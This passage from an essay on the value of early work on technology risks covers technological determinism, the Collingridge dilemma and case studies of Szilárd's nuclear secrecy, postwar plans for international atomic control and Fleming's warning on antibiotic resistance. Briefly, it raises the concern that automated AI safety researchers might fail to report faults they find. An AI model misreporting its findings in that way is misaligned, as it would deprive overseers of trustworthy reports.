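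Drago also says that people who truly thought an outcome inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This seems unfair, because Barnett and colleagues think the outcome is fixed but accept that people can affect when it happens, and they want it to happen sooner.

The obvious counterexamples to determinism are nuclear power, which the United States nearly stopped building, and human cloning, which nobody has pursued. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They apply determinism to technologies that bring large, quick advantages and have no substitute. They concede that even these can be regulated and delayed, and claim only that nobody can give them up for good.

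That is a large concession, because ten years of delay, or a rule about safeguards, may be all that an early planner wants. The essay's opening claim that technologies arrive "in roughly the same way" would rule out changes in their character, but simultaneous invention is poor evidence for it. Two inventors can invent the same device and leave others to decide who may use it and under what rules.

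Drago mainly objects that the theory is unfalsifiable, because if people leave a technology unbuilt, a determinist can always reply that it wasn't decisive. The objection is fair unless determinists name the decisive technologies in advance. Barnett and colleagues do name nuclear weapons as a test. Many countries built and stockpiled them despite efforts to limit their spread.

The history of nuclear weapons shows that the prospect of a decisive military advantage doesn't force every state to pursue it. Tetlock's study lists 22 countries that looked like plausible nuclear powers in 1988 or 1997. By 2022, three had tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers, Israel had an undeclared arsenal, and several others, including Sweden, Brazil and Argentina, had abandoned old programmes and not revived them. Most of the 22 did without the most powerful weapon in existence. Some, such as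 Germany and Japan, could rely on an ally's weapons, and the list doesn't show that the whole world could have done without nuclear weapons.

Dafoe's 2015 academic analysis gives a more careful account of when determinism holds. He argues that military and economic competition pushes people to adopt technologies, whereas historians who reject determinism often say that a technology only creates an option and people choose whether to take it. Once one group uses a technology to gain an advantage, the others have to adopt it or lose ground to that group. Determinism therefore works best as a description of large societies over long periods, when rivals are competing hard. It doesn't describe single decisions or design details well, and historians who study inventions closely find people arguing and changing their minds at that level.

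On this view, some efforts fail because other forces in the system undo them. Dafoe gives the example of Germany and Japan, which returned to their prewar paths of economic growth within about a decade of the Second World War despite enormous destruction. Other choices last, such as the straight boulevards of Paris, which he says helped cavalry reach riots quickly and which still shape how people move through the city. He advises people to work where their effects will last, not where competition will cancel them out. For AI, a safeguard that costs a company very little is more likely to last than one that halves the speed of its product.

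The strength of competition can also change. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that Mechanize's argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Whether rivals can agree to hold back depends partly on treaties and inspections, which people can work on in advance.

People also disagree about how many good designs there are. Matt Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, gives arguments on both sides. The range of possible technologies is enormous, people explore it haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it, as in Arthur's model. But if only a small part of that range is useful, inventors may arrive at the same designs by different routes. Unlike evolution, they can also look ahead.

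The most direct evidence against determinism would be a technology that people could have built, had strong reasons to build, and didn't. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that history has a surprising number of such technologies, including some that many people at the time thought inevitable. He has collected about 160 candidates, though he says many still need much more analysis. Katja Grace's shorter list, in a 2022 essay on slowing down AI, includes human cloning, geoengineering and some kinds of medical research. One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s until the 2000s.

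Some of the many candidates may not be cases of successful restraint. Early electric cars may have lost to petrol because drivers thought petrol engines more manly, or just because the batteries were too weak. If the batteries were the reason, nobody restrained the technology. The vaccine is a better example, since it had an obvious use and no close substitute, but it also shows that restraint can do a great deal of harm. And few of the cases involve the kind of advantage that drives the competition Dafoe describes. They show that not every feasible technology soon arrives, but not whether rival states could hold back from one that promised both wealth and military power.

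### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge described a different problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people could change it easily, but they don't know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time the harm is plain, whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Its members could still have influenced how cars and cities developed together, but they had no way to foresee traffic jams or smog.

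This problem is harder to escape than the objection from prediction, because waiting brings more information but also makes the technology harder to change. Its severity depends on how much mistakes cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that changing a technology costs £1 million today and the price doubles every two years. Regulators have a 10 percent chance of choosing the right change now and a 60 percent chance in ten years, when it will cost £32 million. Acting now gives them about five times as much chance of success per pound spent.

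That calculation assumes that a wrong change does no harm. If a wrong change does half as much harm as the right one does good, acting now is worse than doing nothing, because

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.35,

while acting in ten years is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, before counting the cost. Collingridge's own advice was to favour decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong. A trial rule that lapses after three years is a better bet under ignorance than a permanent one.

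David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, offers a broader reply with his theory of anticipatory governance. By anticipation he means building the ability to respond, much as a fire brigade trains without knowing which house will burn. His approach has three parts. Foresight means working through many plausible futures without predicting which one will happen. Engagement means asking the public what they want from a technology before companies decide for them. Integration means bringing social scientists into the laboratory, so that researchers think about the effects of their choices while they can still change them.

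Preparing an agency early would shorten the gap between the first signs of harm and a competent response. An agency that already knows how to test AI systems and has access to them could act on a new danger in months, when it might otherwise spend years hiring staff and drafting powers. But if the industry has grown powerful by then, the agency may understand the problem perfectly and still lose the argument. This approach is also hard to test, because people who don't commit to a forecast can hardly ever be wrong. They can spend a long time exploring possible futures without preparing for any of them.

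### Leaving the work to later researchers

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that later researchers will know more, which is also Ord's reason for waiting. Anyone who accepts this argument should save money now and spend it on research later.

The argument becomes much stronger if AI does the research. In a few weeks, automated researchers may be able to repeat everything a field did in 15 years. If, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, an hour of work is worth less the more work others do, the early research would then be worth almost nothing.

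The first reply is that later researchers will know more partly because of earlier work. Ordinary progress in AI will produce some of that knowledge whatever safety researchers do, but if everyone postpones safety research, those who eventually start it will have no teachers, no agreed problems and no record of what failed.

Automated research also needs enough time to matter. Suppose a field works at a steady rate for 15 years, and AI then does a hundred times as much work per year. If dangerous systems arrive a year after that, people will have done 15 of the 115 years' worth of work, or about 13 percent. If they arrive after a month, AI will have added only about eight years' worth, and people will have done 64 percent. These figures are invented too, but they show that the argument depends as much on the time between automated research and dangerous systems as on the skill of the machines.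 That time may well be short, since an AI that can do safety research can probably also help build more powerful AI.

Somebody must also decide whether to trust the results. If the researchers are AI systems whose reliability is in doubt, their assurance that a problem is solved is weak evidence without an independent check. An experiment in which AI systems repair known faults in other models could show that they can take over much routine work. It would be weaker evidence that they can find faults nobody thought to look for, or that they would report them. Methods of checking have to be ready when the handover begins, so people can't leave all the work of developing them to AI systems. This is a good reason to research those methods early, but it doesn't justify early research in general, and a lot of the technical detail can probably wait.

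### What the objections leave standing

The objection that future dangers are hard to predict applies mainly to work on specific dangers, because a general capacity to respond keeps most of its value whichever danger arises. Collingridge's dilemma is likewise a reason not to write detailed rules too early. It is a problem for general capacity only if the people who have that capacity lack the authority to act once the need becomes clear.

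The evidence supports a weaker claim than complete determinism: competition makes a few technologies very hard to refuse. This leaves room for delay, safeguards and institutions that make competition less fierce. Under complete determinism, neither kind of work could change when transformative AI arrives or what form it takes, but people could still prepare for its effects, as a town can build a flood wall without controlling the rain.

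The fact that later people will know more is a reason to build general capacity now, because they will need money and institutions to use what they know. The prospect of AI labour is a stronger objection to building capacity, since training a thousand researchers is a poor investment if machines will soon do their jobs. But money that can pay for computing power would keep its value, and so would institutions with the authority to decide what the machines work on and whether to accept their answers.

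## Atomic weapons: Szilárd's secrecy and the plans for international control, 1933–1946

Between 1934 and 1940, Leó Szilárd made several attempts to influence the development of the atomic bomb, with very different results, and the earliest achieved the least. The usual story, that he foresaw the bomb, hid the idea from the Nazis and persuaded President Roosevelt to build one first, is only partly true. Other scientists and officials tried to put the bomb under international control before a second country could build one.

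### The patent of 1934

By 1933, scientists had been talking about atomic energy for thirty years. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator (quoted in Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel about ten years later. But in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that anyone who hoped to use this energy with existing means was talking "moonshine". He had a sound reason, which was that experiments used far more energy than they released. Physicists could split light atoms by firing particles at them, but nearly all the particles missed.

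Szilárd, a Hungarian who had fled from Germany to London that year, thought of a way round this. Neutrons, which physicists had discovered only in 1932, have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the first reaction would cause two more, those would cause four, and so on. The 80th doubling would bring 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) reactions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

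He applied for a British patent in 1934 without knowing of any element that behaved this way. In his main example, each reaction would cause only one more, so the reactions wouldn't multiply. A carbon nucleus would absorb two neutrons stuck together and release a single neutron, and a beryllium nucleus would absorb that neutron and release another pair. Nobody had ever observed such a pair. He also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, which looked possible because the published masses of the atoms involved were wrong. He saw that a large enough piece of the right material would explode, but he was imagining nuclei that absorbed a neutron and released one or two, and it didn't occur to him that a nucleus might break in half.

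Szilárd assigned the patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret, and the patent office accepted it on those terms in 1936. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, in 1935 he also tried to persuade physicists in Britain to share dangerous results only with colleagues there, in America and in one or two other countries. He warned that action would look premature to most people until it was too late, the same dilemma that Collingridge described 45 years later. The physicists disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the form he then had in mind. Some suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

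In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, whether the patent had been useful. He thought it had not, except that it kept Szilárd interested in the subject. He thought Szilárd wanted British officials to pay for research, but that they had no good reason to, because the scheme depended on a reaction that was not known to exist. Grace couldn't determine whether Szilárd meant to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention. According to MIRI's summary, she concluded that the patent did neither.

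Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that Szilárd was later glad not to have begun his search for a chain reaction in Britain, because the work might have led Germany to the bomb first. If the Admiralty had paid him to bombard one element after another with neutrons, he could have reached uranium by 1936, and Germany would have had three years of peace to exploit the discovery.

On 21 December 1938, Szilárd wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium into much lighter elements, a process physicists soon called fission. Szilárd heard the news in January and cabled to cancel his withdrawal.

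Wellerstein thinks that five years of thought had prepared Szilárd better than anyone to see what fission meant. But his advantage in physics was tiny. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that once fission was public, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week. Unlike them, Szilárd had a plan for what physicists should do about it. That plan is the only lasting product of the work he did ten or more years before the bomb, so his case is less informative about very early action than its top score in the AI Impacts survey might suggest.

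### Asking physicists not to publish

A chain reaction in uranium was possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons, and nobody had measured them yet. Even before the results were known, Szilárd, now in New York and without a job, wanted physicists to agree to keep them from Germany. Fermi, who had just left Fascist Italy for Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" He thought the chance of a chain reaction was about 10 percent, which he called remote. Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, told him that 10 percent isn't remote when the outcome may kill you. Szilárd later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd took it to mean taking precautions against it.

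On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the neutrons too. Fermi wanted to publish, but had agreed to wait because Szilárd and Edward Teller outvoted him. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was part of it. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist,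 went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

Weart gives several reasons why the French refused. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues thought a bomb would take many years, if it was possible at all. They expected industrial power sooner, and needed to publish first to get money for developing it. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan, and the French doubted everyone would stick to it. A news agency had also wrongly reported that an American group had beaten them to the discovery. That group had seen only a few late neutrons from uranium fragments, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

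On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and physicists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

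Weart thinks the campaign very nearly succeeded. If it had, silence might have delayed other laboratories, since only the groups in Paris and New York were doing this difficult experiment. But everyone knew about fission by then, and Szilárd's plan left out the German and Soviet laboratories, which had good reason to look for the neutrons next. A delay of several months seems more likely than one of several years.

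Szilárd also had the right plan but too little influence to carry it out. In the terms used earlier, he had prepared a specific solution but lacked general capacity. He had worked out most of the plan in 1935, but four years later he still had no position and no close ally in Paris. Weart says the French would have found the scheme more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

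Secrecy came a year later. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission without Szilárd's help. The United States was still neutral, and its journals still published fission research. In February 1940 Szilárd wrote a paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, sent it to the *Physical Review*, and asked the editor not to print it. He also used the paper as leverage, letting the government know that he would publish it unless the government acted. He suggested that young physicists should receive extra pay for holding back results, because they still needed to build a reputation. An admiral advised the scientists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

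In June 1940, as the German army was overrunning France, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to the journals asking them to send him every paper on fission. A committee of physicists decided which ones to print. Within weeks, the committee had complete control over American publications on fission, eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

### What secrecy kept from Germany

The most valuable result the Americans withheld may have been a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more nuclei. Graphite is cheap and slows neutrons well, but it is useful only if it absorbs very few of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it absorbs almost none. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George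 Pegram, the physicist in charge of their group, took Szilárd's side.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured the same quantity in Heidelberg and got a figure more than twice Fermi's, probably because his graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. German physicists gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of. Also in January, the National Bureau of Standards was writing to Szilárd about ways to remove boron from graphite. Physicists in Britain had made the same mistake as Bothe, but they could check their result against Fermi's.

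Weart concludes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Bothe would have learned from it that something was wrong with his sample. But Soviet physicists published good data on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and Ord says that the countries that could have used the data apparently didn't notice. People would probably have paid more attention to Fermi, who had a Nobel Prize, but the Soviet paper shows that rivals can miss a published fact.

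A good moderator would have solved only one of Germany's problems. German physicists mostly arranged their uranium in layers, which is less efficient than the lattice of lumps Szilárd had worked out in 1939, and they didn't try a lattice until February 1945. Even with a working reactor, they would have had to chemically separate the plutonium it made and set it off by implosion, squeezing it inwards with precisely shaped explosives. Ord doubts that the Americans could have mastered implosion in time without three particular experts. After their first reactor ran in December 1942, the Americans took another 31 months to test a plutonium bomb, even though they spent about $370 million on the plutonium plant alone.

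Germany never made an effort on that scale. In 1942 its leaders decided against a large bomb programme because they thought it would take too long to affect the war. The best remaining argument that the graphite secret mattered is that a working reactor might have changed their minds, though they would still have been short of materials and workers. Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project on average but may not have mattered much, and this seems about right.

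In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, asked Szilárd whether to publish a short paper suggesting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Szilárd persuaded him to wait. Weart thinks the paper could have given the Germans an essential clue, but according to Ord they had worked out the idea themselves by July.

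Secrecy also gave the Soviet Union information. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, but removed a sentence about a technical problem in reactors from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned that the problem was important. Spies did far more damage. One of them sent Moscow a summary of Britain's main report on the bomb in September 1941, at about the time that American scientists first saw it. So secrecy may have worked against Germany, which wasn't close to a bomb, but it failed against the Soviet Union, which became America's rival.

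Wellerstein still considers the secrecy campaign the most important thing Szilárd did. He told Grace that it got physicists thinking concretely about security and created the first serious system for reviewing their papers. Civilian officials took over that system in 1940, and the army made it part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but it became permanent.

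But Szilárd made less difference than this history suggests. European physicists stopped publishing on fission as soon as the war began, and the American government would surely have imposed secrecy by the end of 1941. Szilárd brought it forward by a year or so, for a handful of papers. He may also have influenced the form it took, since physicists set up the first controls themselves. Neither he nor anyone else had planned the system that lasted, and he later argued for open publication.

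### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939 Szilárd began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He visited Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen, and the plan to warn Belgium became a letter to Roosevelt, which Szilárd drafted and Einstein signed on 2 August. Physics World gives the popular account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt, delivered the letter in October 1939, and Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, an army officer said that morale, not weapons, won wars. The physicist Eugene Wigner replied that in that case the army could manage with a smaller budget, and the officer agreed to give the physicists some money. The committee promised $6,000 for graphite, which arrived the following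 spring. Between the end of June 1939 and spring 1940, nobody in the United States did any experiments on whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

Wellerstein told Grace that the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time even if Szilárd and Einstein had never sent the letter. Other parts of the government, such as the navy's research laboratory, were already looking into fission and would have set up a similar committee. The turning point came in 1941, when a British committee reported that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. Briggs filed the report away, and Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. Oliphant helped to convince Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran America's wartime research. Bush then took control of the work and pushed it towards production.

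The spending fits this account. Ord puts government spending on the programme at about $15 million in the first three years of support and more than a hundred times that in the next three. Grace found no sign that Briggs's committee caused the later acceleration. The letter may even have done some harm, if the British report would have reached a more energetic official without the committee. On the other hand, the committee kept several physicists working on uranium who might otherwise have gone into radar or other war work.

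The British research had begun partly because of the French paper that Szilárd tried to suppress. If Joliot-Curie had agreed to wait, Thomson might not have warned his government in April 1939, and the report that convinced Bush might have come later. Szilárd's campaign for secrecy tended to slow everyone down, while his letter was meant to speed up his own side. He wanted both because he feared a German bomb above all, but the combination makes his overall effect on the timing of nuclear weapons very hard to estimate.

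### A race against a programme that was far behind

The scientists who pressed for an American bomb did so mostly because they thought Germany might get one first. The fear was reasonable in 1939. Germans had discovered fission, Germany still had excellent physicists, and its War Office had a secret uranium project by the end of April.

The Allies still feared a German bomb after German leaders decided against a large programme in June 1942. That September the Americans put General Leslie Groves in charge of their own programme and gave it the highest priority, and by June 1944 it employed about 125,000 people. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies, who repeatedly sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water, did so little spying on its programme. They made a serious effort only after the Normandy landings. Work on the American bomb continued after Germany surrendered, about ten weeks before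 the first test.

In peacetime the United States might not have agreed to spend 0.4 percent of its national income in a single year on a weapon that might not work. The bomb could then have arrived later, perhaps by as much as ten years. The Soviet Union would also have been slower, because it copied much of the American work. If the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in 1953, an agreement to control it might have been easier to reach. All of this is uncertain, because fission was public knowledge, several governments were interested, and a bomb that first appeared during a crisis of the 1950s could have been just as dangerous.

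Szilárd and Einstein deserve little of the blame for this. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, though he thought the danger of a German bomb gave him some excuse. If Wellerstein is right about the letter, Einstein blamed himself for something that would have happened anyway. The planners' more avoidable error was to assume that the fear of 1939 would stay justified. By 1943 better intelligence on Germany would have cost almost nothing compared with the Manhattan Project, and it could have shown them that no rival was close behind. It is doubtful that they would have stopped, since by then they also saw the bomb as a way to end the war with Japan and impress the Soviet Union.

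### Plans made before the first test

During the war, Szilárd, Bohr and Bush all foresaw that if one country had the bomb, others would feel driven to build one too. Wellerstein, who is sceptical about the patent, told Grace that they were visionary on this point. The prediction was simpler than most in this history because it didn't require guessing how a bomb would work.

Roosevelt had made it hard for scientists to act on such ideas. When Bush told him about the British report in 1941, Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small committee of senior officials. Bush told the scientists to help build the bomb and leave policy alone. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, because the politicians spent so little time on the subject and the scientists did much of the best thinking about it.

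Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, nevertheless urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. He hoped this would build enough trust for the countries to control it together. Ord says Roosevelt was persuaded, but Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. Roosevelt's support, if it was ever firm, didn't last. In September 1944 the two leaders signed a note rejecting any such approach and calling for steps to make sure Bohr wasn't leaking secrets to the Russians.

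Ord argues that in hindsight the plan risked little, since Soviet spies already had the information, though he isn't sure it was wise given what people knew at the time. The spying also weakens the case for the plan, because Western leaders would have been offering Stalin secrets he was already getting. They could still have shown good faith, but it is hard to believe that this alone would have persuaded him to do without a bomb.

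Bush and his colleague James Conant made a similar proposal at the end of September 1944. They told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that any technically advanced country could catch up within three or four years. They wanted scientists to exchange information freely under an international body whose staff could enter laboratories and military sites in every country. Their forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under five years later. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years, and officials who believed him had much less reason to seek an agreement quickly.

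In practice the British and American governments were trying to make their monopoly last. By the end of the war they controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Ord points out that this couldn't work for long, because low-grade ore is common.

In June 1945 a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilárd, wrote the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make other countries distrust any American proposal for control. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, with observers from other nations. Four senior physicists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, considered this idea for the government and reluctantly concluded that no demonstration was likely to make Japan surrender. Teller later suggested that using the bomb in war might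 frighten people into keeping the peace. Ord thinks both effects were probably real and that nobody knows which was stronger.

On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, Szilárd and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on known terms before using the bomb, but it never reached him. By then people had written several good memoranda about international control, but the American government had no agreed policy and had not discussed the subject with the Soviet Union. At Potsdam a week later, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon.

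### The offer of 1946

After Hiroshima, international control became popular for a while, even among military men. In September 1945 Bush advised Truman to share scientific knowledge with the Soviet Union. He argued that the Russians would learn a good deal through spying anyway, and that the bomb was useless as a threat in negotiations because the United States couldn't really use it. "There is no powder in the gun", he wrote. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to work out a plan.

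Dean Acheson, a senior official at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, oversaw the American proposal, and Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 argued that inspectors could never reliably catch a government building bombs if it ran its own uranium mines and reactors, because the same plants can serve power stations and bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the mines, run all the dangerous plants, and license governments to do only the safe work. Inspectors wouldn't need to judge what a country meant to do with a mine or an enrichment plant, since having one would break the rules. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized those on its territory, other countries would know at once and have many months to respond before it could build bombs.

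Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch kept the international authority but added penalties for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan to ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up international controls, the reverse of Baruch's order.

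| | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and its controls | Ban the making and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The US gives them up once the controls work | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checking | The authority owns or manages dangerous plants and inspects everywhere | Governments enforce the ban at home, and countries discuss international controls later |
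| Punishing violators | No veto | The veto stays |

Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs without any way to check whether anyone else was building them, though its scientists would still have known how to make more. In December the commission approved a version of Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

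Stalin would probably have refused the original report's plan even if Baruch had not added penalties and an end to the veto. Stalin had expanded his own atomic programme immediately after Hiroshima, and his government objected to foreigners inspecting and owning plants on Soviet soil, which was the report's central proposal. People often blame Baruch's demands for the failure of the talks, and the demands did make the plan easier to refuse. The two bombs the United States tested in the Pacific that July, during the talks, can't have helped either.

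It isn't clear that more time would have solved this. If Roosevelt had accepted Bohr's advice in 1944, the United States and the Soviet Union could have begun talking while they were still allies and before anyone had used an atomic bomb. That might have slightly improved the odds of an agreement, with very little downside. But the two sides still wouldn't have known how to disarm safely while they distrusted each other. The satellites that later let them count each other's missiles without entering each other's territory didn't exist yet.

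In August 1946, while the talks continued, Truman signed a law that made nearly all information about atomic weapons secret, even from Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Some of the ideas in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report came back later in weaker forms. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons, but governments still own the plants.

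## Antibiotic resistance: Fleming's warning of 1945

In December 1945, the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming shared a Nobel Prize for penicillin with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain. Fleming had discovered it in 1928, when a mould got into one of his culture plates and killed the bacteria around it, and Florey and Chain later turned it into a drug. Fleming ended his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), with a warning that people who took too little of the drug could make bacteria resistant to it. Unlike Szilárd in 1939, he was famous, and governments asked for his advice.

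Fleming reasoned that some bacteria in an infection need more penicillin to kill them than others do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sore throat contains a billion bacteria, and ten of them can survive a small dose. A large dose kills them all, but a small dose leaves those ten alive, and after 27 doublings they become more than a billion. Nearly all of these can survive the small dose, and a few may survive a larger one. Fleming said that it was easy to produce resistant bacteria in the laboratory with doses too weak to kill them, and that this had "occasionally happened in the body".

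Fleming thought shops might one day sell penicillin to anyone. In his example, a Mr X buys some for a sore throat and takes too little, which makes his streptococci resistant. He infects his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. Fleming's moral was "If you use penicillin, use enough." He had made the same point to the *New York Times* that June. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* quotes him as saying that a "thoughtless person playing with penicillin" is morally responsible when someone else dies of the resistant infection.

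### How much he got right

Fleming was right that careless use would breed resistant bacteria and that other people would die of them, but his example of a streptococcal sore throat was unlucky. The usual cause is *Streptococcus pyogenes*, the group A streptococcus on Grace's list of neglected vaccines. *The antibiotic course has had its day* points out that this species has never become resistant to penicillin, and *Integrative Reverse Genetic Analysis Identifies Polymorphisms Contributing to Decreased Antimicrobial Agent Susceptibility* reports that nobody has documented a resistant strain in nature.

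He was also partly wrong about the cause. In most of the resistant infections that now threaten patients, the resistance didn't come from underdosing the germ being treated. An antibiotic also reaches the harmless bacteria in the gut and on the skin, and favours any that resist it. These can cause an infection later, or pass their resistance genes to other species. A longer course gives the resistant bacteria more time to multiply, so "use enough" can be bad advice. But Lauri Hicks, who directs the antibiotic stewardship office at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scientific American that a full course matters for some infections and may matter less for milder ones, and that patients who feel better should ask a doctor before they stop.

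A planner who took Fleming's warning literally would have worried about patients taking too little of an antibiotic, but overuse by people and farms has been the larger problem. Controlling antibiotic sales helps with both underdosing and overuse.

### When the danger arrived

Researchers had documented penicillin-resistant bacteria before Fleming's warning. AI Impacts wrongly wrote in its 2020 survey that the first documented cases came more than 20 years after it. According to *The Silent Pandemic*, Chain and Edward Abraham found in 1940 that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* could make an enzyme that inactivates penicillin. Penicillin kept with an extract of the bacteria at body temperature for three hours lost all its power to stop bacteria growing. In 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon documented resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections. *Brief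 Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* reports four resistant strains from patients that year.

The survey's successor at AI Impacts, *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023), uses the correct date and places the first resistant infections in the early clinical trials, three years before the lecture. The lead time therefore depends on which event counts as the start of the danger.

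| Event | Date | Years after the lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Chain and Abraham find an enzyme that inactivates penicillin | 1940 | −5 |
| First resistant infections in patients | 1942 | −3 |
| Most *S. aureus* infections in hospitals are resistant | Within a few years of 1945 | A few |
| Penicillin goes on sale in a form people can swallow | 1951 | About 5 |
| Over 80 percent of *S. aureus* infections are resistant, in hospitals and outside | Late 1960s | More than 20 |

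Stewart dates the problem's becoming urgent to the late 1960s, because companies then began to find fewer new antibiotics and journalists and researchers began to take resistance seriously. The word "superbug" first appeared in 1966, in *Look* magazine. The late 1960s is a reasonable choice, but resistant *S. aureus* was already killing people around the world in the 1950s. Fleming was predicting where a process already under way would lead, as Tetlock's nuclear specialists were.

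The error in the survey matters because lead time had almost half the weight in its scores. This case scored 7.1 out of 10, just behind Szilárd, but would score about 4 with no lead time instead of 20 years.

### How the case compares with AI

Stewart asked whether early work on antibiotic resistance resembled work on AI risk, and found that the resistance work was easier in most respects. He counted about 20 years of warning about resistance, compared with the 16 years since the first Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI held in 2006. But resistance spread gradually over decades, which gave people time to react, and he doubted that AI would do the same.

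The problem was fairly new. Doctors had seen syphilis resist an older drug, arsphenamine, but they disagreed about why. They were used to the danger of overdoses, but a patient who took too little penicillin could pass on resistant bacteria that killed someone else. Still, bacteriologists could breed resistant bacteria and study them in a dish. Stewart notes that nobody could study a superhuman intelligence this way.

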